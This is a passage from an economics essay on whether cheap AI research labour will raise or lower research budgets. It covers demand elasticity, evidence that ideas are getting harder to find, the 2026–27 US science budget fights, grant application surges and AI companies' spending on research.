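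A large fall in price also raises the share of spending that comes from the firms that respond most. If each group in the table keeps its own ε and the cost of research falls to 35% of its old level, small and medium firms' share of business research spending rises from about a third to just over half. Total spending then falls to 64% of its old level, compared with 59% if every firm has an ε of 0.5. The difference is modest because large firms start with most of the spending.

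If the price keeps falling, ε could eventually decline instead, as firms run out of worthwhile projects. This may already be true of large, research-intensive firms, which can usually borrow for any project they think will pay.

AI could also add worthwhile projects, by helping a chemist think of new ones or by making analyses feasible that weren't before. A tax credit only makes existing projects cheaper. If AI does add projects, firms will want more research at any given price. Strictly, this is an increase in demand and not a higher ε, but anyone comparing prices with spending would measure it as a higher ε.

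In the worked example, firms would have to want roughly 55% to 70% more research at any given price for total business spending to hold steady. If only the large, research-intensive firms found new projects, they would have to want about 2.7 times as much.

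## Whether ideas are getting harder to find, and what that means for budgets

Cheap AI lowers the cost of a day's research, but the cost of a discovery also depends on how many days it takes. Several economists think that number has been rising for most of a century. If they are right, a day's research has to get cheaper every year to keep the cost of a discovery the same. If it doesn't get cheaper fast enough, discoveries will cost more, but science budgets won't necessarily grow to cover the increase.

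### The Romer and Jones equations

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model of growth in which researchers build on everything already known. It later won him a Nobel Prize. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, set out its central equation, which in slightly simpler notation is

new ideas per year = δ × S × A.

Suppose new ideas arrive at a rate of δ × S × A, where S is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas so far, and δ measures how productive researchers are. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ × S. A constant number of researchers therefore keeps knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate, and twice as many researchers make it grow twice as fast.

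The second prediction failed. The United States has far more researchers than it used to, and its economy grows no faster. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a version that fits this better:

new ideas per year = δ × S × A^(1−β).

The growth rate is now δ × S × A^(−β), where β describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If β is zero, the equation is Romer's. If β is between 0 and 1, a researcher finds more ideas in a year than her predecessors did, because she has more to build on, but those ideas increase the larger stock by a smaller percentage. If β is above 1, she finds fewer ideas than they did. People say that ideas are "getting harder to find" in both the second and third cases, which causes much of the disagreement.

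Whenever β is above zero, steady growth in knowledge requires ever more research effort. If β is 3 and knowledge grows by 1.5% a year, research effort has to grow by 4.5% a year.

### Eighteen times the effort

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by research effort. For chips, crops, companies and the whole economy, it measures effort in "effective researchers", calculated as research spending divided by the average earnings of college-educated men. Clancy's review for the OECD, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives a hypothetical example in which scientists earn $20,000 a year in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000. An industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950 and $80 million in 2000 has 1,000 effective researchers in both years, even if half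 the money goes on equipment. Effort in this sense is a research budget expressed in salaries, so the results are directly about spending.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. It adds up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while the number of components on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The estimated fall ranges from 8-fold with the narrowest industry-wide count of chip research spending to 26-fold with the broadest.

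An earlier version of the paper, by Bloom and colleagues (2017), gives figures for other fields. The crop figures here cover research on improving seeds and protecting crops from pests and weeds.

| What improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy's overall productivity | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | about −5% |
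| Chip density | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold | −6.2% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | up 2-fold | down 3.8-fold | −3.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Deaths from heart disease (effort measured by clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | −7.2% |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | up 3.8-fold | down 9.2-fold | −11.1% |

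Cotton is the exception, and cancer research was one for a while. Each published cancer trial was associated with more years of life saved in the mid-1980s than in 1975, but that number then fell sharply.

The figure for the whole economy is the most relevant to national budgets. Research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but growth itself slowed by a little less than half. The rest of the fall comes from dividing that growth by 23 times as much research effort. The calculation therefore assumes that growth would have risen 23-fold if ideas had stayed equally easy to find, and it counts anything else that held growth back as lower research productivity. The decline was also slower later in the period, when research productivity fell 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, or about 2.5% a year.

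### New technologies, and two ways to count progress

Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that case studies of this kind overlook the main source of progress. According to Clancy, they think technology advances much more through new inventions than through improvements to old ones. People stopped trying to breed faster horses and built cars, and then the telephone and the internet made many journeys unnecessary. Research on each technology could become less productive without research as a whole doing so, because researchers would keep moving to younger fields.

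Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity also falls on measures that cover new technologies as well as improvements to old ones. Longer patient survival, for example, can come from an old drug or from gene therapy, and a company's sales can grow because it improves a product or replaces it. Other economists found the same decline for companies in China and Germany. But a company's sales can also grow because its market does. The productivity of the whole economy should reflect every new technology, but it also changes when people spend more on services or move house less often. Guzey and Rischel think nobody should use it to measure innovation.

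Researchers also disagree about whether to measure progress in percentages or absolute amounts. In Clancy's example, American spending on agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That gain was 1.5% of the yield in 1980 and 1% in 2008. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas got harder to find because the same effort produced a smaller percentage gain, while their critics would disagree because yields rose by the same amount each year.

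Clancy finds that both sides largely accept the data. With few exceptions, a constant percentage improvement has required more and more research. Most evidence from science itself fits this pattern. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of science Nobel Prizes went to work published in the previous 20 years, and now only about half do. Scientists also cite recent papers less than they used to.

The cause is less clear. Discoveries may get harder to make as research goes on, or the institutions of science may have got worse. Clancy mentions that companies have retreated from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and scientists are under pressure to write papers that others will cite. Cheaper cognition could help with the first problem by letting scientists search further for the same money. It would do little about a career system that rewards safe projects, and might just help scientists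 produce more of those projects.

### More patents per dollar, but less growth

Fort and colleagues tried to separate how ideas are found from what happens to them afterwards. They matched Census Bureau records on American private employers from 1977 to 2021 with the patents those firms received. They then studied how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth.

The first relationship has held up well. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research by 10% could expect about 2.5% more patents. In the 2010s, it could expect about 4.6% more. An increase in trivial patents doesn't seem to explain the result. Fort and colleagues counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Breakthrough patents per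 dollar rose sharply and then fell, but ended above their initial level.

Part of the conflict with Bloom and colleagues comes from the choice of firms. They studied publicly listed companies, whose patents per dollar did fall. Meanwhile, invention was moving elsewhere, and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s.

Another part comes from the two meanings of "harder". If each patent represents a fixed amount of new knowledge, a rise in patents per dollar means that β is below 1. β could still be above zero, because a growing flow of patents can add a shrinking percentage to the stock of knowledge. But a β below 1 is hard to reconcile with the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues calculated for the whole economy, which would mean that doubling the economy's productivity makes research about a tenth as productive. Something other than a shortage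 of ideas has probably inflated that estimate.

The second relationship, between patents and growth, suggests what that might be. In the late 1970s, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster over five years. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. Inventive firms still do well, perhaps better than before, but the growth that firms share, after accounting for their own patents, size and age, has declined since the early 1990s.

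These are correlations, and a firm with a popular product may both grow and patent more. Companies also keep many good ideas secret instead of patenting them. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth than patented ones and could be getting scarcer. I think their results are still enough to reject the claim that researchers have become 41 times worse at finding ideas, but not the claim that each percentage point of growth takes much more research than it once did. Funders who want growth have to pay for that extra research whichever explanation is right.

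### Whether ideas have become harder to sell

The magazine Asterisk goes further, concluding from an earlier version of the same study that ideas are as easy to find as ever but harder to sell. In its example, a seed company develops better varieties every year, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or don't want the risk, so yields stagnate even though the research is going well. Asterisk cites evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and that firms trailing their industry's leaders now catch up more slowly.

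The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the argument to AI. If a shortage of ideas isn't what holds growth back, millions of artificial researchers may not speed it up much. Other possible obstacles include regulation, an ageing population with fewer new businesses, and large companies that use political connections to keep competitors out. Nathan Goldschlag, who co-wrote the study, works for the group, so its article is more an extension of the study than independent support for it.

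When ideas spread slowly, the effect on research budgets depends on who loses. Asterisk reports that the stock market values the average patent less than it used to. If inventors really earn less from each idea, they have less reason to pay for research, and cheap AI has to make up for that before it can raise spending. But Fort and colleagues found that the link between a firm's patents and its own growth has not weakened. The losses may therefore fall mostly on other firms that would once have copied or built on the idea. Inventors would then have as much reason to fund research as before, even though society gets less from it.

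### What a fall in cost could offset

In the earlier worked example, a tenfold fall in the price of cognition lowered the cost of research to 35% of its old level. Suppose research productivity meanwhile falls by 5% a year, so that each unit of progress needs about 5% more research every year. The cost of progress returns to its old level after

ln(1 / 0.35) / 0.05 ≈ 21 years.

A one-off saving of 65% offsets about 20 years of decline in research productivity. It offsets about 15 years at the 6.8% annual decline that Bloom and colleagues found for chips, and about 40 years at the 2.5% annual decline of recent decades. After those 20 years, costs are back where they began, but the saving is still worth having because without AI, progress would cost nearly three times as much as it does today.

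Each further fall in the price of AI would save less than the one before. If AI gets 13 times cheaper every year, the cost of research in the worked example falls by 68% in the first year, 38% in the second, 14% in the third and 4% in the fourth. By the fourth year, the saving is too small to offset a 5% annual decline in research productivity. Even free AI would offset only about 35 years of that decline, because the experiments would still cost the same. To offset more, AI would have to take over some of the experimental work or make researchers better at choosing what to study.

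The 20-year estimate also holds only if funders use AI to make the same progress for less money. In Jones's equation, research productivity falls because knowledge grows, not because time passes. If cheaper research makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the easier discoveries also run out 1.7 times as fast. The more research funders add in response to the lower cost, the sooner the saving disappears.

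### Who pays when ideas get harder

When ideas get harder to find, a given amount of progress costs more, and funders can respond by spending more or by accepting less progress. Their choice depends on ε, the demand elasticity, as it does when the cost falls. If the cost of progress rises by 5%, spending changes by about 5% × (1 − ε).

| ε | Spending after a 65% fall in the cost of research (start = 100) | Effect on spending of a 5% fall in research productivity | Years until the cost of progress is back at its old level |
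|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | up 2.5% | 16 |
| 1 | 100 | no change | 13 |
| 1.5 | 170 | down 2.5% | 11 |

Harder ideas and cheaper cognition always push spending in opposite directions, so they cannot both make budgets grow. If ε is above 1, cheap AI raises spending, but funders spend less as research gets harder. If ε is about 0.5, as evidence from tax relief suggests it is for business, harder ideas raise spending but cheap AI lowers it. In the second case, spending falls from 100 to 59 and takes about 16 years to return to 100, whereas without AI it would have kept rising from 100.

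The past century seems to support a low ε, but, as with drug discovery, demand was changing as well as cost. Since the 1930s, the cost of a percentage point of growth, measured in salaries, has risen 41-fold, and American spending has risen 23-fold for somewhat more than half the growth. Taken at face value, those figures imply an ε of about 0.16. Over the same period, however, the country became much richer, new industries appeared whose profits depended on research, and the Cold War gave the government reasons to fund science that had little to do with productivity. A simple comparison of costs and spending counts the effects of these changes as responses to the rising cost of ideas.

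Chips show how much demand matters. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of only 0.2 for them, the lowest of any field they studied. Progress on chips uses up opportunities slowly, and research productivity fell quickly only because companies did so much research. They did so much because nearly every industry wanted faster computers and kept buying them. Ideas also got harder to find in American agriculture, but in Clancy's example total research stayed roughly constant for almost three decades, and the percentage growth of corn yields slowed by a third. Some of the research money moved towards corn, but funders did not increase total spending on agricultural research to keep growth at its old rate.

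### When adoption limits growth

If the main obstacle is getting people to use new ideas, cheap research attracts less money because it is only part of what a new product costs. Suppose research makes up a fifth of the cost of developing a product and bringing it to customers, and the rest goes to factories, marketing, training and regulatory approval. If research gets 10% cheaper, the product costs only 2% less. Even if companies respond strongly by launching 4% more products, they buy only about 4% more research, so ε is 0.4. In industries where adoption is expensive, cheaper research may therefore give companies many more products worth launching and still reduce what they spend on research.

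AI may also be worth more outside research than in it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* starts from official American figures for 1988 to 2022. Output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year, and company-funded research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that. Publicly funded research probably added a similar amount. Research as a whole would then explain about a fifth of the growth, while more machines, buildings and other capital explain about half. The rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

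The United States spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour, so an AI that can replace workers in general has a far larger market outside research. Epoch AI adds that much of the value of research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it, which makes research an even less attractive use of AI. It expects most AI systems to generate revenue from ordinary work, even once they can do everything a researcher does.

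The estimate of a fifth is probably too low. In standard growth models, including the one Bloom and colleagues use, better technology is one of the main reasons firms invest in more capital, so some of that investment should be attributed to research too. Epoch AI also considers the opposite extreme, in which research drives all growth that capital and labour don't explain. Even then, it estimates that a 1% increase in research spending raises output only about half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

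Research can be a good investment even if it contributes little to growth, because the country spends so little on it. If research caused only a fifth of growth in income, the simplest calculation by Jones and Summers would give about $2.70 of benefit per dollar instead of $13. Their corrections could raise that figure or lower it to about $1. Epoch AI's figures therefore weaken the case for a large increase in research spending, but they don't show that current spending is wasteful.

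Widespread automation could still raise research budgets by raising incomes. If AI increased American income by half and research kept its present share, total research spending would rise from roughly $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. Cheaper research cognition would not have caused that increase, and spending might have grown more if research had stayed expensive.

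## How governments and grant agencies set research budgets when AI does more of the work

Legislatures mostly set a research budget by adjusting last year's, and their agencies then spend nearly all of it whatever a unit of research costs. Within that year, the price elasticity of demand for research (ε) is therefore automatically 1, so it can't be used to predict what the legislature will do at the next vote.

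Agencies can use the savings in different ways. One sign of their choice is the success rate, the share of applications they fund:

success rate = budget / (average grant × number of applications).

Suppose an agency has $100 million and receives 1,000 applications for grants of $500,000. It funds 200 of them, or 20%. If AI lets scientists do the same projects for $400,000, the agency can spend the same $100 million in two ways. It can cut grants to $400,000 and fund 250 projects, or keep them at $500,000 and fund 200 projects that can each be more ambitious.

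Agencies usually have more good proposals than they can fund. A former director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) told Congress in 2021 that it was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing. At that rate, project costs would have to halve before NSF's existing budget could fund every good proposal, even if scientists thought of no new ones.

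Congress funds research through 9 of the 12 regular spending bills rather than voting on a single total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025). NSF shares a bill with the FBI and the Census Bureau. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* divides $81.06 billion among the agencies in that bill and gives the Census Bureau substantially more money because the 2030 count is approaching, so the cost of a census could easily affect NSF's budget more than the price of AI does.

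### The case for cutting and the case for adding

A legislature can change the research budget over several years. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, warn that scientists who show how many research tasks AI can take over may prompt budget cuts. Research lacks the political protection that health and defence have, because its benefits are harder to trace back to the spending.

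Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 2.1 million preprints in which scientists who used language models produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. If breakthroughs don't increase too, a sceptical politician will see many more papers and little to show for them. AI-written proposals also reveal less about an applicant's ability, so agencies may spend more on weak projects.

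Castellacci and colleagues want scientists to explain that AI moves work around and adds checking, but doesn't reduce the total labour research needs. Scientists have an obvious interest in that message. It is based partly on a theoretical model of academic workload, in which AI takes over some tasks, increases the need for judgement and creates new tasks such as verifying output. The message could be wrong in a field where AI can do most of the work.

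The opposite argument is that research budgets should grow because each dollar now buys more research. This holds only if the next projects are good enough. Suppose AI doubles the number of projects a dollar pays for, and an agency with an unchanged budget funds twice as many. The best project still unfunded will usually be worth less than the best unfunded project was before. If it is worth 70% as much, an extra dollar brings 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times the benefit it used to, which strengthens the case for a bigger budget. If it is worth 40% as much, an extra dollar brings only 0.8 times the old benefit, and the legislature could reasonably spend less. The break-even point is 50%, which corresponds to an ε of 1.

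### The American budget in 2026

The Trump administration has asked for more money for AI in science while proposing deep cuts to most civilian research. In *Science: A New Golden Age*, a July report to the president, science adviser Kratsios (2026) predicted that AI would speed up every stage of research. He expects running experiments and checking results to remain bottlenecks, so he wants the government to invest in replication, shared data and automated laboratories. NSF is putting an initial $380 million into laboratories that scientists can program remotely.

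Kratsios also recommends fully funding the Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025 to apply AI across federal science. The day after his report came out, the White House promised contributions from more than 15 agencies in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which would require it to grow about 7% a year.

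Most of the $5 billion the U.S. has pledged for AI in scientific research is not new money for science. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kratsios told Congress that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal funding for scientific research would fall in 2027.

The administration has nevertheless proposed the largest research and development budget in American history. As Donovan points out, most of it is for defence. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the request for defence research, development, testing and evaluation at $343.7 billion for fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). Most of that would pay for developing and testing weapons and other military systems. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration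 Budget Request* (2026) lists only $8.2 billion for the Pentagon's basic and applied research, less than 3% of the request.

The table shows the main changes to science in the request, with figures from the House Science Committee, the University of Washington and the trade magazine R&D World.

| Agency or programme | Change requested for 2027 |
|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | down $5 billion |
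| National Science Foundation | down $4.8 billion (55%) |
| NASA science | down $3.4 billion |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | down $1.0 billion (54%) |
| Defence basic and applied research | down $1.3 billion (13%) |
| Department of Energy, including nuclear weapons | up $4.8 billion (10%) |

If Congress agreed to all of this, total American research spending could rise while university laboratories closed. The increase would come from weapons programmes and would have little to do with the price of research cognition. Estimates of AI's effect on public science therefore have to exclude most defence spending.

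### What Congress has done

Congress has so far resisted the largest proposed cuts. Borges reports in *Innovation Lightbulb* that the administration asked for a 56% cut to NSF's budget for fiscal year 2026. Congress voted $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that Congress also largely preserved core research funding across the main science agencies.

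The House and Senate disagree on science funding for 2027. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that House appropriators backed cuts of 20% to NSF and 17% to NASA's science programmes, while the Senate's November drafts give both a modest increase. The fiscal year began before the chambers agreed, so Congress passed temporary funding until 11 December.

On 8 December the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee proposed extending government funding to 19 March 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). The bill contains full-year budgets only for Congress itself and for military construction and veterans, according to the committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). The bills that fund NSF, NASA and NIH would have to wait.

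Temporary funding mostly continues the previous year's rate of spending, so budgets set this way don't respond to price, at least in the short run. If the extension passes, NSF will still be working in March 2027 from a budget that Congress settled in January 2026. At the pace Roodman and Bye estimate, the price of a given level of AI performance will have fallen more than tenfold between those dates.

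A vote to fund research doesn't guarantee that the money reaches scientists. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and about large gaps between planned and actual spending for 2026. He said he wasn't aware of the details.

### Whether AI savings were a reason for the cuts

The administration's published explanations aren't based on AI savings. Kratsios complains that scientists spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork, that universities charge too much for overheads, and that agencies favour established institutions and safe ideas. He points out that companies now fund far more research than the government does. At the hearing, he defended a plan to give political appointees more power over grants, saying that too few applicants propose groundbreaking work.

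In a memorandum on the 2028 budget, Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, tell agencies to favour basic research over later-stage development and the physical sciences over the life sciences. They also want more private funding in federal projects, including at least $3 of private money for every federal dollar spent on prizes. They don't ask agencies to return money on the grounds that AI has made research cheaper.

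About two thirds of NIST's cut comes from removing one-off projects that Congress added for 2026, and about half of the rest from closing a programme that advises small manufacturers.

NSF's forecast is also hard to reconcile with AI savings. Under the budget request, its research and education funding would fall by 58%, and it expects the share of applications it funds to drop from 18% to 7%. If the number of applications and the size of grants stayed the same, a 58% cut would lower that share to about 7.6%. So NSF seems to expect to fund far fewer projects, rather than the same projects with smaller grants. The request would also cut NSF's spending on AI research below its 2025 level.

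The timing also suggests that AI savings didn't cause the cuts. The administration first asked for a cut of this size to NSF in May 2025, six months before it launched the Genesis Mission. The first Trump administration had also tried to cut NSF and NIH in 2017, years before ChatGPT. Officials may have unpublished reasons, and the promise of AI may make cuts easier to defend, but there is very little evidence that AI savings caused these cuts.

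AI takes money from other science more directly through the Genesis Mission. The mission draws on existing agencies' budgets, so funding one of its projects usually leaves less for other work. A biologist who loses a grant this way loses it to a competing project, not because AI is doing her old project more cheaply.

The Genesis Mission's goal of doubling research productivity within ten years would not make up for the proposed cuts either. Even if productivity doubled immediately, NSF would get only about 91% as much research as before from 45% of its old budget.

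### Europe, Britain and China

Other governments can buy similar AI at similar prices, but their research budgets are moving in different directions. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed €175 billion for the European Union's next research programme, which runs from 2028 to 2034. The current seven-year programme has about €95 billion, so this would be a rise of more than 80% before adjusting for inflation. The Commission argued mainly that European industry needs to become more competitive. The final sum depends on the member states and the European Parliament.

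Britain's 2025 spending review promised £86 billion for research over four years. Annual spending would rise from £20.4 billion in 2025–26 to just over £22.5 billion in 2029–30, or about 2.5% a year, which may do little more than keep up with inflation. China's central government budgeted about 398 billion yuan for science and technology in 2025, 10% more than the year before. Kratsios notes that China's total public and private research spending has by some measures caught up with America's after adjusting for local prices, and he cites this as a reason for the United States to reform its system quickly.

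The price of research cognition has fallen for all these governments, so it can't explain why one plans a large increase, another plans little change and a third proposes deep cuts to civilian science. Competition with other countries, economic growth and domestic politics explain these differences much better. AI might still be pushing all the budgets up or down a little, but nobody could detect that from so few cases. Governments made several of these plans in 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI, and may revise them.

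### Cheap writing and the competition for grants

AI has a more immediate effect on the number of grant applications. Kratsios describes a young scientist who spends two to four months drafting a proposal, collecting preliminary data and getting her university's approval. AI can't remove all of that work, but it can make the writing much faster, and a scientist who saves a month may use the time to apply for another grant.

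It makes sense for one scientist to use AI to submit more grant applications, but if everyone does it, nobody gains. Suppose 1,000 scientists each submit one application and an agency can afford 200 grants, so the success rate is 20%. If AI leads each scientist to submit two, the rate falls to 10%, the scientists still receive 200 grants in total, and reviewers have twice as much to read.

The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships attracted 17,058 applications in 2025, about 65% more than the 10,360 of the year before. The budget covered roughly 1,650 fellowships, so the success rate fell from about 16% to just under 10%. AI probably contributed to the increase by making applications easier to write, but the disruption of American science and the shortage of academic jobs may have contributed too, and the totals don't show how much each did.

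Since 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted no more than six applications per calendar year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It set the limit because some scientists were submitting very large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round, and it suspected that AI tools had generated some of them. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written.

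NIH's limit of six applications a year stops extreme cases but probably does little to reduce the total number, because NIH said that few scientists had been submitting more than that. If most scientists went from one application a year to three, they would all stay within the limit, but reviewers would have about three times as many applications to read. The ban on AI-written applications is also difficult to enforce, since reviewers often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a polished paragraph.

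Falling grant success rates are weak evidence about AI's effects. Donovan notes that NIH applicants had only about a one in five chance of funding even before the second Trump administration. Budget cuts lower the rate directly, as in NSF's forecast. Kratsios and Vought want more grants of five years or longer, with all the money set aside in the first year, which can also lower the rate by leaving less for other new grants that year.

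A hypothetical agency with a budget of $100 million a year awards five-year grants worth $1 million a year, so it normally starts 20 grants a year and has 100 running at once. If it switches to setting aside the full $5 million for each new grant, it still owes $80 million to older grants in the first year, and the remaining $20 million pays for only four new ones. It can start eight in the second year and doesn't return to 20 until the fifth. With 100 applicants a year, the success rate would fall from 20% to 4% and then recover, even though the budget and the number of applications stayed the same.

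Kratsios and Vought also recommend "fast grants", which would require only a few pages and give applicants an answer within a month. These would save honest applicants a lot of time, but they could attract still more applications, because an AI system can write a few pages in minutes. Another of the administration's ideas, the "golden ticket", would let a single reviewer recommend an unusual proposal that a committee might reject. That might help good ideas stand out among many polished proposals, if the reviewer has time to find them.

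Easier proposal writing also weakens one argument for larger budgets. When the Genesis Mission chose its first 278 projects, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the remarkable number of high-quality proposals pointed to opportunities for more investment. He may be right, but a large number of proposals is weaker evidence when each takes little effort to write. The useful evidence is the quality of the best rejected projects, which experts have to judge by reading the proposals carefully.

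## What AI companies spend on research now that AI does much of it

AI developers are the first large research employers to use AI research labour widely, so they are an early test of how cheap cognition affects a research budget. Unlike a legislature, they can change their spending within months. Most of their experiments run on computers, so AI can do more of the work than it could in a biology laboratory. Their costs and staff numbers have risen quickly, but they had strong reasons to grow even without AI research labour.

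### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) cites the company's securities filing, which says that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is less certain than the code figures because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

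Other companies have moved the same way. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, says in his newsletter *Import AI 455* that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's figure that AI generates half of the company's new code. At OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours that people in the research organisation work. In June 2026 agents were still doing less than people. One researcher in ten uses more than $7,000 of tokens a day, and $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million over 250 working days. These figures use the price outside customers pay, and OpenAI's own cost is probably lower.

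Research has sped up much less than coding. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

### Staff and spending have both risen

Anthropic first published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

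| Anthropic | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | about 940 (end of 2024) | about 5,300 (September 2026) | up 5.6-fold |
| Personnel costs | about $0.54 billion (first half of 2025) | $3.15 billion (first half of 2026) | up 5.9-fold |
| All operating costs | $10.6 billion (second quarter of 2026) | $17.5 billion (third quarter of 2026) | up 65% |

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's costs for all of 2025 were about $9.7 billion. Anthropic spent about $14.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, even excluding stock-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations. Costs are defined differently in the two figures, but that doesn't explain a gap this large.

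Anthropic's staff grew about 2.7-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff at leading AI companies had earlier grown two- to threefold a year, starting in 2022, when AI did almost none of the research. Anthropic has therefore kept hiring at roughly the old pace while Claude took over most of the coding. This is evidence against the simplest version of the replacement view, in which a company that can automate its engineers' main task stops hiring engineers.

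These figures are weaker evidence about researchers because they cover the whole company. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and a company growing that fast needs more salespeople, lawyers and support staff. Research staff could have grown much more slowly than the staff as a whole. The rise in personnel costs also exaggerates the growth in paid work. Of the roughly $2.6 billion increase, $1.9 billion was stock-based pay, which can rise just because the company becomes more valuable. Cash pay rose by $510 million.

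### How the research money divides

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about $2.80 for every dollar of personnel costs. This spending covers both research and running Claude for customers, and the company's published totals don't separate the two. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, but Epoch couldn't separate staff costs from the company's other costs.

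In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared each company's spending on research computing with the estimated cost of its final training runs, the computations that produce the models it releases.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 23% |
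| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, computer-generated training data, and unreleased models. Exploration therefore costs far more than building the final product, even at two Chinese companies that spend a small fraction of what OpenAI does. MiniMax's spending fits the idea that followers might need less exploration because they can copy what works, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

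These figures support the view that experiments take up most of the budget in AI research, but they can't show whether that share is growing, because they cover only one period for each company. They also leave out staff costs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

Nobody outside the companies knows what they spend on AI research labour. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing devoted to running its own coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The cost of running the agents could now be anywhere from trivial to major.

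Total costs and headcount rose, and research spending almost certainly did too. It is uncertain whether spending on computing has grown faster than spending on staff within research budgets.

### Two estimates of how well thinking replaces computing

The elasticity of substitution, σ, would help predict that split. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate it between researchers and the computing they use for experiments. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and they infer σ from how much more computing per employee companies then used. A company that minimises its costs, with a constant σ, chooses

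ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant,

where K is research computing, H is the number of employees, w is their pay and r is the price of a calculation.

Whitfill and Wu applied this to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, pay from company accounts and job advertisements, and computing prices from the cost of renting chips. Their first estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

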